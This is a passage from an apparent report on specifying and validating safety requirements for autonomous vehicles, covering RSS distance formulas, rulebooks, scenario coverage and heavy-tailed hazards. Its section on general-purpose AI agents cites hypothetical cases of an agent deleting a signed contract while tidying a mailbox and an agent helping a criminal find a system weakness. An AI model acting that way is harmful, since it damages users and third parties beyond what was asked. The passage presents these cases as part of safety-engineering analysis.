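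In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues derive invariants from human eyesight. They reason that if people cannot see a change in an image, the detector's answer should not change either. Using a measure based on human vision, they found that random noise in one street photograph remains invisible up to a variance of 0.067. They then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran YOLO v4, which is from the same family of networks as SMIRK's recogniser. It mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car it had missed in the clean image.

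A single photograph cannot establish how often this happens, but the experiment shows that a requirement can be precise and testable even though nobody has defined a traffic light. Hu and colleagues do not yet have a method for changes they cannot express as a formula, such as different clothes on a pedestrian.

### Training data as an implicit specification

When developers cannot write a definition of a pedestrian, they collect examples, which then serve as the specification. If annotators label a person on a kick scooter "pedestrian", they have decided how the car will classify such people, perhaps without realising it.

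Spanfelner and colleagues had already described a set of examples as only a partial specification, and Salay and Czarnecki explain why it is a poor substitute for a written one. A written rule covers every case that fits it, potentially an infinite number, whereas a training set is finite and may not represent what the car will encounter. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain too few of them, and traffic can change after the developers have collected it. Agreement between the network and its training examples doesn't verify the network, because training produces that agreement. Images held back for testing provide better evidence, but if they come from the same collection, they share its omissions.

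Learning therefore shifts the engineers' problem, as Burton and colleagues point out, from deriving a specification to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They imagine a detector that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

Salay and Czarnecki would have engineers write a specification of what the images in the data must cover. A reviewer could then check the images against it and notice that wheelchair users are missing, provided the specification mentions them. Before any training begins, engineers would also have to decide which safety requirements they can specify completely and program acceptably. They would have to specify and program those, and use machine learning only for the rest.

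Another approach is to specify how wrong a network may be. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), networks such as YOLO and the lane detector LaneNet do not have error specifications. The paper starts from a controller that would keep the car safe if perception were perfect. A "perception contract" sets bounds on the real network's errors, which can grow in rain or fog, and the software uses the contract to correct the network's output so that the car stays safe. The paper demonstrates the method on the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's offset from the centre of its lane. Engineers can measure errors in both because each has a true value, but the method does not help them define what counts as a pedestrian.

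### Traffic rules, custom and judgement

Even if a car recognised everything correctly, its developers would still have to specify good driving. The traffic code does not do this for them, partly because its rules conflict. An obstacle may block the lane when the only way round crosses a double solid line, or a light may turn green while another car is still stuck in the junction. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine crossing on red with its siren and lights on. The robotaxi obeyed the signal but broke the rule to yield to emergency vehicles.

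The law also leaves much to judgement. Under the duty of care in tort law, people must take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. What is reasonable depends on social norms that change over time, and courts clarify it case by case after accidents.

Drivers also follow unwritten rules, some of which contradict the written ones. Many people roll slowly through stop signs when nobody is coming. One manufacturer programmed its driving system to do the same at up to 5.6 mph and had to recall it, because the law requires a full stop. Police may overlook the habit in a human driver, but a manufacturer that writes it into a specification has documented a decision to break the law.

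### Ranked rulebooks

If rules conflict, developers can rank them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, did this. Each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the degree of violation. A speed rule might count the seconds that the car spends above 45 km/h. A rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The scheme excludes no outcome, because the car still needs to choose the least bad option when every option is bad.

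A rulebook puts such rules in order of priority. If the order is complete, the software compares two paths by the most important rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. Avoiding a collision ranks above staying behind the double line, so the car in the blocked lane crosses the line. The order is incomplete if, for example, nobody has decided whether staying in the lane matters more than leaving space beside a parked car. The rulebook then permits either choice, and each manufacturer can decide for itself. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists traffic law, local culture and consumers' expectations as possible sources of the rules.

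An experiment with nuTonomy's planning software shows how much the order matters. While the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input in which two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², at which the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision.

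When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the wrong-way vehicle harder.

Censi and colleagues want national and global regulation, following public debate, to settle the priorities among rules that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving them to engineers. They consider every priority open to discussion except human safety at the top. Full coverage would also require many rules. Their production software used about 15 in a limited domain, and they estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

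Another weakness of strict ranking is that no gain on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. If the top rule measured collision risk finely enough, the car would never drive, because staying parked is always slightly safer. The scheme allows engineers to give two rules equal rank and add up their violations with weights, but then someone has to choose the weights. A rulebook also contains only the rules people put into it. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because clearing the way took precedence over staying stopped. Reviewers could have seen that order in a rulebook, but only if it had included a rule about school buses.

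### The safe following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, went further and tried to express careful driving in formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. They start from the fact that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. A car with traffic on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS has a more modest aim: the car should never cause an accident, and it should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It formalises five rules of common sense:

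- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way if another road user fails to grant it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rule about the vehicle ahead becomes a minimum distance. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car is accelerating at that moment, continues to do so until its response time is over, and then brakes only moderately. The distance must be large enough for both cars to stop without touching:

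d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b₁. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. If the formula gives a negative value, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is half a second, the acceleration 3 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's 8 m/s².

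| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response time at the original speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 |
| Braking distance of the rear car, now at 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 |
| Minus the braking distance of the front car | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| **Safe distance** | | **43.2** |

The result is close to the 40 metres that a driver would leave under the familiar two-second rule.

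When the gap becomes too small, RSS also requires the rear car to respond. After the response time, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The gap was still sufficient just before the situation became dangerous, so the prescribed braking ends without contact, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. Others have since checked such distance rules by formal verification, as in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

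### What the formula assumes and leaves out

The proof depends on the numbers that engineers put in. Changing one or two of them in the example has large effects:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The response time is one second | 63 m |
| The front car stops instantly, as if it had hit a wall | 68 m |
| The rear car is on ice and brakes at 2 m/s² | 101 m |
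| Both cars are on ice and brake at 2 m/s² | 26 m |

The last row follows from the formula, although it looks wrong. If the front car also slides, it travels 100 metres before stopping, and the rear car may use that space. The shorter distance is safe only if the front car does not reach a dry patch or hit something.

No driver knows how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming very hard braking makes the guarantee more reliable, but the car then has to leave so much space that it disrupts traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values. Regulators would have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for usable roads, so the formula still depends on the judgement it was meant to replace. The professional association IEEE has published a standard on the assumptions in such models, IEEE 2846-2022 (cited in *eRSS-RAMP*, 2024).

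In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Mobileye's owner, Intel, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how physical conditions affect the safe following distance between cars. Slopes, bends, worn tyres, wet brakes and patches of ice all change how hard a car can brake, sometimes during a manoeuvre. For two cars at 25 metres per second, the distances they calculated range from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each can brake. A car that always prepared for the worst case would be useless on a summer day. They propose dividing the operational design domain into small parts, such as a flat, dry motorway or an icy hill, and proving a distance for each. The car must then determine which part it is in, and it can be wrong.

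They also found a case that the original analysis did not cover. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision on the way. Suppose that in the example the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The rear car's calculated stopping point is then behind the front car's, so the formula gives a negative number and the required distance is zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car during the response time and another 1.5 metres before their speeds match, so the cars collide if they start less than 2.4 metres apart. Koopman and colleagues added a correction. An error like this in a short formula about two cars on a straight road suggests that longer specifications could easily contain others.

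RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so it depends on the perception software. Its principle of not insisting on right of way would have applied to the woman crossing the road in Tempe, but it could not have helped a car whose software kept losing track of where she was going.

RSS needs further assumptions about pedestrians. Assuming that people accelerate and stop at 2 m/s², Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a person standing in a residential street needs a margin of 50 centimetres. Many parents would want more room around a child. On a road where cars have priority, RSS allows a car to drive as if people will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out too close for the car to stop, the car is not at fault under RSS. The person is still injured, and a city that wants fewer injuries may prefer slower cars.

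According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can also assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from the prescribed response in a way that turns out to benefit other road users.

Researchers continue to develop the model, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026). There are also other formal definitions of careful driving. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to judge whether a car could have avoided a simulated collision. Its main reference is a braking model tied to a United Nations regulation. A second driver model and RSS serve as additional checks, because the verdict might depend on the definition used.

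### Would a short list of forbidden outcomes be enough?

Engineers could perhaps avoid all this detail by forbidding a few outcomes, such as hitting a person, hitting an object or leaving the road, rather than defining good driving. The list would be short, most people would agree with it, and it would apply to any kind of software. It would also avoid part of the perception problem, since a car that must not hit anything has less need to distinguish pedestrians from other objects.

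Taken literally, however, the list is impossible to satisfy in traffic, because it rules out all collisions and other drivers can always cause one. Even coming close would require the car not to drive at all. Developers therefore have to weaken "no collisions" to "no collisions that the car causes" or "few collisions", which bring back questions of responsibility and acceptable risk.

A forbidden outcome also lies in the future, but the car has to act now. To obey the rule, the planning software needs a condition it can check immediately, such as the 43-metre gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, emphasises that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles will behave. The list contains no such assumptions, so engineers have to add them.

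A specification of safe driving needs many rules besides a ban on collisions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* collects incidents that such a ban would not cover. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had injured a person, but they delayed and distracted crews. Robotaxis have also dragged downed power lines along a street and driven into wet concrete, and a group of them became stranded when a concert on another street overloaded the mobile network. In the Cruise accident, the car began dragging the pedestrian after the collision, and a rule against collisions does not specify what a car should do once one has happened.

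Some harms are visible only when incidents are counted together. Of the fire department's 74 incidents, 11 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country. No single trip breaks a rule about fairness between districts. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses alongside human injury, but leaves the definition of "safe" to each safety case.

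A short list of forbidden outcomes is best understood as another partial specification, like the height limit for pedestrians. A car that often produces one of these outcomes is unsafe, but avoiding them all does not make it safe, because it may still block an ambulance.

### Requirements failures in aviation

Aircraft makers have decades of experience in writing safety requirements, and their record suggests that the difficulty is not limited to cars. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all accidents of modern aircraft to problems in validating requirements and none to verification. They divide the development of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its environment to completing the safety case. A wrong requirement can result from mistakes in the early steps, such as hazard analysis, or from organisational failures.

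The verification methods behind this record are fairly simple. Engineers rely mainly on code reviews, automated analysis of the program text and testing, with very little mathematical proof. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to apply them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it "extremely difficult" to write and validate good safety requirements, and even harder to analyse hazards. One reason is that solutions create new problems. If engineers add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, they have to consider what happens when that system fails, and repeat the analysis until they find no new problems.

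Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Although a component failed, they class the crashes as a failure of requirements because the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of such a fault.

The finding follows partly from the way people classify causes. If software meets its requirements and the aircraft still crashes, the requirements were wrong by definition. When verification is nearly perfect, almost every remaining software accident therefore counts as a requirements failure. The record shows that better verification could not have prevented some of the remaining accidents, but it does not prove that aviation's requirements are poor. Road vehicles probably face a larger problem, since a robotaxi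 has no trained pilot to take over when its requirements do not fit the situation.

### General-purpose AI agents

An autopilot has a known purpose, but a foundation model, such as a large language model, is a general AI component that developers build into many different products. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the model's maker can hardly carry out the first five of their eight steps, because the environment, the requirements and the hazards depend on the product. The developers of each product have to carry out those steps.

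*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) arranges systems by how much of the work AI does. Self-driving cars are at one end, with much conventional engineering around their learned parts. Systems built for a single purpose, such as logistics, come next, followed by products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model. Agents are at the other end. They combine a general model with instructions and the ability to act, for instance by pressing buttons on a screen or making travel reservations, and people use them for almost any task a person can do at a computer.

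Correctness is hard to specify and check for such an agent. Bloomfield and Rushby sum up the usual standard as "I know it when I see it". An agent can also cause harm without making a mistake, for example by doing exactly what a criminal asks and helping them find a weakness in a computer system.

The vocabulary of ISO 21448 fits general agents badly because they have no fixed intended function or operational design domain. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a mailbox and it deletes a signed contract. The only specification was the user's request, which did not mention contracts. Every request creates a new semantic gap, and the person writing the specification is usually not an engineer.

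Bloomfield and Rushby propose to assure the deployed application instead of the model. A company that offers an agent for booking business travel can list hazards, such as spending too much, booking the wrong date or disclosing passport details. It can then set requirements, such as a spending limit and a confirmation before each purchase, and build a safety case for that use. The company treats the model as an untrusted component and uses other software to check its actions. Bloomfield and Rushby also call aligning opaque models "intractable", but their two-page position paper offers little evidence for this strong claim. Their proposal does not depend on that claim, because a company would need to know an application's hazards even if its model were well aligned.

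A different proposal, "guaranteed safe" AI, combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, and aims to give quantitative guarantees about a system's behaviour. The British research agency ARIA runs a related programme. Bloomfield and Rushby see the proposal as an exception to the weak forms of assurance they found elsewhere, but object that it covers only three of their eight steps. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, the validation of requirements or the overall safety case, which they regard as the most important and error-prone parts. Another problem is that nobody knows how to write the formal safety specification for a general agent.

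Limiting an AI agent to a fixed function, such as booking travel, makes it easier to assure, but the agent loses the other abilities that made a general model attractive. Restricting a car to certain roads involves the same tradeoff. Even within one application, some outputs are harder to check than others. Ordinary software can test whether a proposed timetable double-books a room. Checking whether a letter misleads a client would probably take another AI model, and someone would have to specify what that model should reject.

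## Open environments and hazards nobody has listed

Even good requirements cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In a closed environment, engineers can list nearly everything the machine will meet. Requirements leave out more in an open environment, which engineers cannot fully describe at design time because it is too varied or changes.

An automated shuttle on a fenced track comes close to operating in a closed environment. Its builders know every station, gradient and vehicle on the line, and the fence keeps out most other things. A fallen tree or a person climbing the fence can still surprise them, so open and closed environments differ only in degree. But the shuttle can stop for anything on the track, whereas a city car that stopped for every unexpected object would block the street.

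Open environments also exist away from roads. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes mobile robots that work in open yards among cyclists and other moving objects. To steer around an object, a robot has to anticipate the object's speed and direction. If the safety engineers did not know that a certain kind of object moves about the yard, the robot may swerve as specified and still hit it. An emergency stop requires fewer assumptions, but a robot that stops often gets less work done.

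### The four scenario areas

ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, such as a car approaching a junction while a cyclist overtakes it. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table's list of the four resulting areas comes from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), and its examples are invented.

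| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car passes a parked van on a dry street | Area 2: low sun dazzles the camera at a junction where testers have noticed the problem |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car meets a carnival float that nobody considered, and stops correctly | Area 3: the car fails to detect a kind of clothing that nobody thought to test |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Engineers move a known hazardous scenario from area 2 to area 1 by changing the function. To reduce area 3, they have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, and each one they find moves into area 2. Software changes can also make a harmless scenario hazardous, as Waymo's update did with stopped school buses.

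ISO does not require area 3 to be empty. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, a 2023 literature review, engineers have to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no limit on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Probability matters more than number, because a thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century are less of a problem than one that occurs every week.

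Whether a hazard is unknown also depends on who is asked. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) distinguishes known unknowns, hazards that people have identified but understand imperfectly, from unknown unknowns, which nobody has identified. It describes the 1987 stock market crash as a known unknown to a few people and an unknown unknown to almost everyone else. In the same way, a carmaker's area 3 may contain hazards that any local driver could name, such as the "Pittsburgh left", the custom of letting a driver turn left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes. Asking local people is therefore an easy way to make area 3 smaller.

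### Counting combinations

Engineers often build scenarios from a list of factors, such as weather, light, road type and the behaviour of other road users. Twelve factors with five values each give 5¹², or 244,140,625, combinations. A simulator that took one second per combination would run for almost eight years, and a thirteenth factor with five values would extend that to nearly 39 years.

Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of tests. Engineers choose tests so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Twelve factors with five values each form 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values.

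| What the tests must include | Number of combinations | Covered by one test |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of two values | 66 × 25 = 1,650 | 66 |
| Every combination of three values | 220 × 125 = 27,500 | 220 |
| Every combination of all twelve | 244,140,625 | 1 |

A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 1,650 pairs. This works well if one or two factors are enough to cause a failure. But suppose a camera misses pedestrians only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the person is pushing a bicycle. The tests will include low sun with a wet road, and a wet road with a bicycle, but they may never combine all three. Fifty tests can cover at most 11,000 of the 27,500 three-way combinations, or 40%.

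Testing can also miss a problem because of the values chosen for a condition. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, imagines a car trained on dry days and wet days but not on the damp roads that remain after rain. The software might treat a damp road as fully dry, and a test plan that lists only "dry" and "wet" would not reveal this.

Testing more combinations of the listed factors does not help when a relevant factor is missing from the list. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. If clothing colour is not among the twelve factors, engineers could simulate all 244 million combinations with pedestrians in dark coats and miss the weakness. Patel and colleagues mention a scenario generator based on combinatorial testing; its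 developers acknowledged that it depends on experts to choose the parameters.

Sometimes every object is familiar and only the relation between them is new. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a portable one. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a list of objects does not distinguish them. The car should stop for the pedestrian, let them cross if they want to, and continue, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign around. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that tracked the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back half. An entry for "bus" on a list of objects would not have revealed that weakness either.

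### Gaps in the operational design domain

Developers sometimes report the percentage of an operational design domain that their scenarios cover. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) shows how much this percentage depends on the categories chosen to describe the domain. If the only categories are "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", a database can reach 100% with almost no content.

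The same paper distinguishes coverage of the domain from coverage of the recorded data. A team can catalogue every event in its recordings and still miss events that could occur in the domain but were never recorded. The paper also distinguishes coverage from completeness, meaning whether the descriptions contain all the relevant details. A database might contain every recorded pedestrian crossing but leave out what the pedestrians were wearing.

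The description of the domain can have gaps too. Suppose it specifies rain, fog and daylight but not smoke. If smoke from a grass fire drifts across the road, neither the engineers nor the car can determine from the description whether the car is still inside its domain. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, count such a gap as a defect in the requirements. They call discovering requirements "a huge and necessarily incomplete task" for anything but the simplest domain, and expect the cost to rise with the domain's size.

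Even the listed conditions are hard to quantify. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes five groups of triggering conditions: the environment, the infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the car's own behaviour. Estimating how often each occurs would require new kinds of statistics, and the conditions depend on one another. Fog, for example, changes how people drive, so multiplying the frequency of fog by the frequency of sudden braking gives the wrong estimate of how often they occur together.

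Pooling data helps because one organisation's recordings may contain an event that another's lack, but it cannot supply an event that none of them recorded. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the European project SUNRISE has developed a common interface to scenario databases run by different organisations, and its successor SYNERGIES is working on measures of how representative and complete the combined collection is.

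### The argument from open contexts

Alexander Poddey and colleagues at Bosch turned these difficulties into a general argument in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. Its main premises are these:

1. An open environment has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no finite description of it is complete.
2. The purpose of the system is partly implicit. People can judge what a car should do in a particular situation, but nobody can identify all the situations that matter.
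3. The behaviour of a complex system emerges from the interplay of its parts, so engineers cannot describe it completely either.
4. Environment, purpose and system depend on one another. Metal structures near the road matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may not matter unless a sensor responds to it. Engineers therefore cannot choose a representative sample of situations without analysing all three.
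5. Engineers have to rely on simplified models, and they usually derive the tests from the same models as the design. A wrong assumption in the design then reappears in the tests, and the car passes.
6. The environment keeps changing after release.

Poddey and colleagues conclude that nobody can formally prove the assumptions behind an autonomous system in an open environment, and that engineers have to keep checking them for as long as the system operates.

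The most serious objection is that safety does not require a complete description. ISO requires the absence of unreasonable risk, and an infinite number of situations can carry a very small total risk. Many differences between situations are irrelevant, such as whether the object blocking the lane is a sofa or a mattress. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that developers could argue that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either known or so similar to known ones that the correct answer follows. Koopman, who is pessimistic about the industry's progress, agrees that the question was always whether developers could catch enough rare cases, not all of them.

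Poddey and colleagues largely accept this. They say that a perfectly valid system is unattainable and that developers should aim for a system without unacceptable losses. The first three premises then matter less, because they rule out a proof of completeness that safety doesn't require. The other three still matter, because showing that the remaining risk is small requires a representative sample, tests that don't repeat the designers' mistakes, and an environment that stays reasonably similar. How closely engineers can meet these requirements is an empirical question, and depends partly on whether the remaining risk comes from a few common problems or many rare ones.

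### Heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. They see about 1,000 surprises and fix the cause of each.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
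| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs improve safety by 1%. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when events that are each very unlikely together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if surprises are heavy-tailed, driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence from known hazards looks good.

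The example assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. A better general ability, such as stopping for any solid object, could remove thousands at once. Repairs can also fail or cause new problems, which would make the results worse than the table shows. The two worlds in the example are extremes, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one long-tailed distribution fits both ordinary and rare behaviour in recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from several continents. This finding is about how strongly behaviour varies, so it does not show how many kinds of surprise exist.

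### Estimating how much is still unseen

A developer can get some idea of which world a car is in from its own records. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises and 150 of them were of a kind seen only once, about 15% of the next surprises will be of a new kind.

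This works because the next surprise is in much the same position as each of the 1,000 already recorded. Of those, 150 were the only one of their kind, so each would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. The next surprise therefore has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. If surprises occur once every million miles and engineers fix every kind they have seen, the remaining ones will occur about once every 6.7 million miles.

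In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, almost none of the 1,000 observations would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to zero. In the example with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the observations would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Future surprises come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. A fleet that collected its data in Phoenix cannot use the estimate for Boston.
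- Surprises occur independently. If one storm floods 50 roads, the record gains 50 similar surprises, which lowers the estimate without making new kinds any less likely.
- Somebody noticed and recorded every surprise, or at least a fair sample of them.
- Analysts sort surprises into kinds in a sensible and consistent way. If they treat every surprise as unique, the estimate is 100%. If they put them all in one category, it is zero.

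For safety, two surprises should count as the same kind if one repair would fix both, but engineers may not know whether it will until they have made it. The basic estimate also gives a harmless pause the same weight as a fatal crash.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from kinds that nobody has seen to kinds with too few examples. They also define a version that gives more weight to dangerous cases. In one test, they divided recordings of two people wearing motion sensors into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, which spread the same data over many more cases. With a still finer division of wearable data, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar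 for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

The 95% is less alarming than it seems, because any data set looks sparse when divided finely enough, and a model can often handle a rare case because it resembles common ones. Pal and colleagues calculated their results from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything nobody observed. The experiments therefore show how sparse the data were within the sample, but do not test the estimate of what lay outside it.

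In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) asked how much data a developer needs. They trained a neural network to sort motorway scenarios from highD, a collection of German traffic recordings, into categories based on the vehicles' positions and speeds. They made several catalogues of different sizes and calculated how often each category occurred. They then treated collecting every category as a "coupon collector's problem", like completing a set of picture cards from random packets. They simulated drawing scenarios at random until every category had appeared, and repeated this many times to find how many draws were needed to see them all with the desired certainty.

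Finer categories describe traffic better but require more data. If all categories were equally common, a developer would need about 29 scenarios on average to see each of 10 categories at least once, and about 519 for 100 categories. Real categories are not equally common, so the number of scenarios needed depends mostly on the rarest ones.

Roßberg and colleagues account for unknown scenarios by adding an imaginary category and choosing its probability themselves, and the result depends largely on that choice. A developer needs about 30,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing a category that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, but three million if it occurs once in a million. The calculation cannot determine which rate is right. It is still an improvement on methods that describe scenarios with a fixed set of tags, which, as Roßberg and colleagues point out, cannot detect a scenario that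 the tags do not cover. Their own network has a similar limit, because its only inputs are positions and speeds, so it would not detect a mattress on the road.

### Recognising the unfamiliar on the road

If developers cannot list every hazard, the car might still be able to detect when it meets something unfamiliar. Novelty detection software compares each new input with the system's earlier data. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, rejects images unlike its training data. Pal and colleagues point out that their measure has a different purpose. It estimates before release how much of the expected use is covered by too little data, while a novelty detector judges one input at a time during operation.

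One measure of novelty is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, which is high for improbable events. Engineers have to assume a probability distribution to calculate it, and they may choose the wrong one. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) tests how much this matters. In one experiment, 1,000 values came from a normal distribution, but the calculation assumed a distribution with heavier tails. The estimated probability of an observation at least as surprising was still fairly accurate when it was based on the actual distribution of the surprisal scores. Engineers can therefore set a reasonable alarm threshold with an imperfect model, as long as the data used to set it resemble what the car will encounter.

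Improbable events are not always important. A particular number plate is very improbable, but seeing it teaches a driver nothing about traffic. Bayesian surprise instead measures how much an observation changes a system's beliefs, by comparing the probabilities the system assigns before and after the observation. According to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), several measures of this kind depend heavily on the initial beliefs, which are hard to choose and partly subjective.

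*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applies surprise measures to traffic that Waymo's cars recorded. In one case a vehicle suddenly cut in front of another, and in another the lead vehicle stopped abruptly during a right turn. The software predicts a range of movements for each vehicle and scores how far its actual movement differs from those predictions. This can identify strange behaviour by a familiar kind of road user, but only if the perception software has already detected it.

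False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If it examines ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it will raise 36 false alarms an hour. A car that braked at each of them would be dangerous.

The opposite error is harder to measure. A detector compares inputs using the features the system has learned, so it may miss a difference that those features do not represent. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene, which a car may classify as a familiar, harmless strip of plastic, missing that it means "keep out". Koopman adds that machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in such cases. Salay and Czarnecki describe another method, which runs two different driving systems in one car and checks for disagreement. This can expose a weakness that only one system has, but if both were trained on data without yellow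 clothing, they may agree on the same wrong answer.

### Change after release

Even a complete list of hazards would go out of date. Manufacturers introduce new kinds of scooter and delivery robot, and cities convert traffic lanes into cycle tracks. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir conclude that developers never finish discovering requirements because the world keeps changing.

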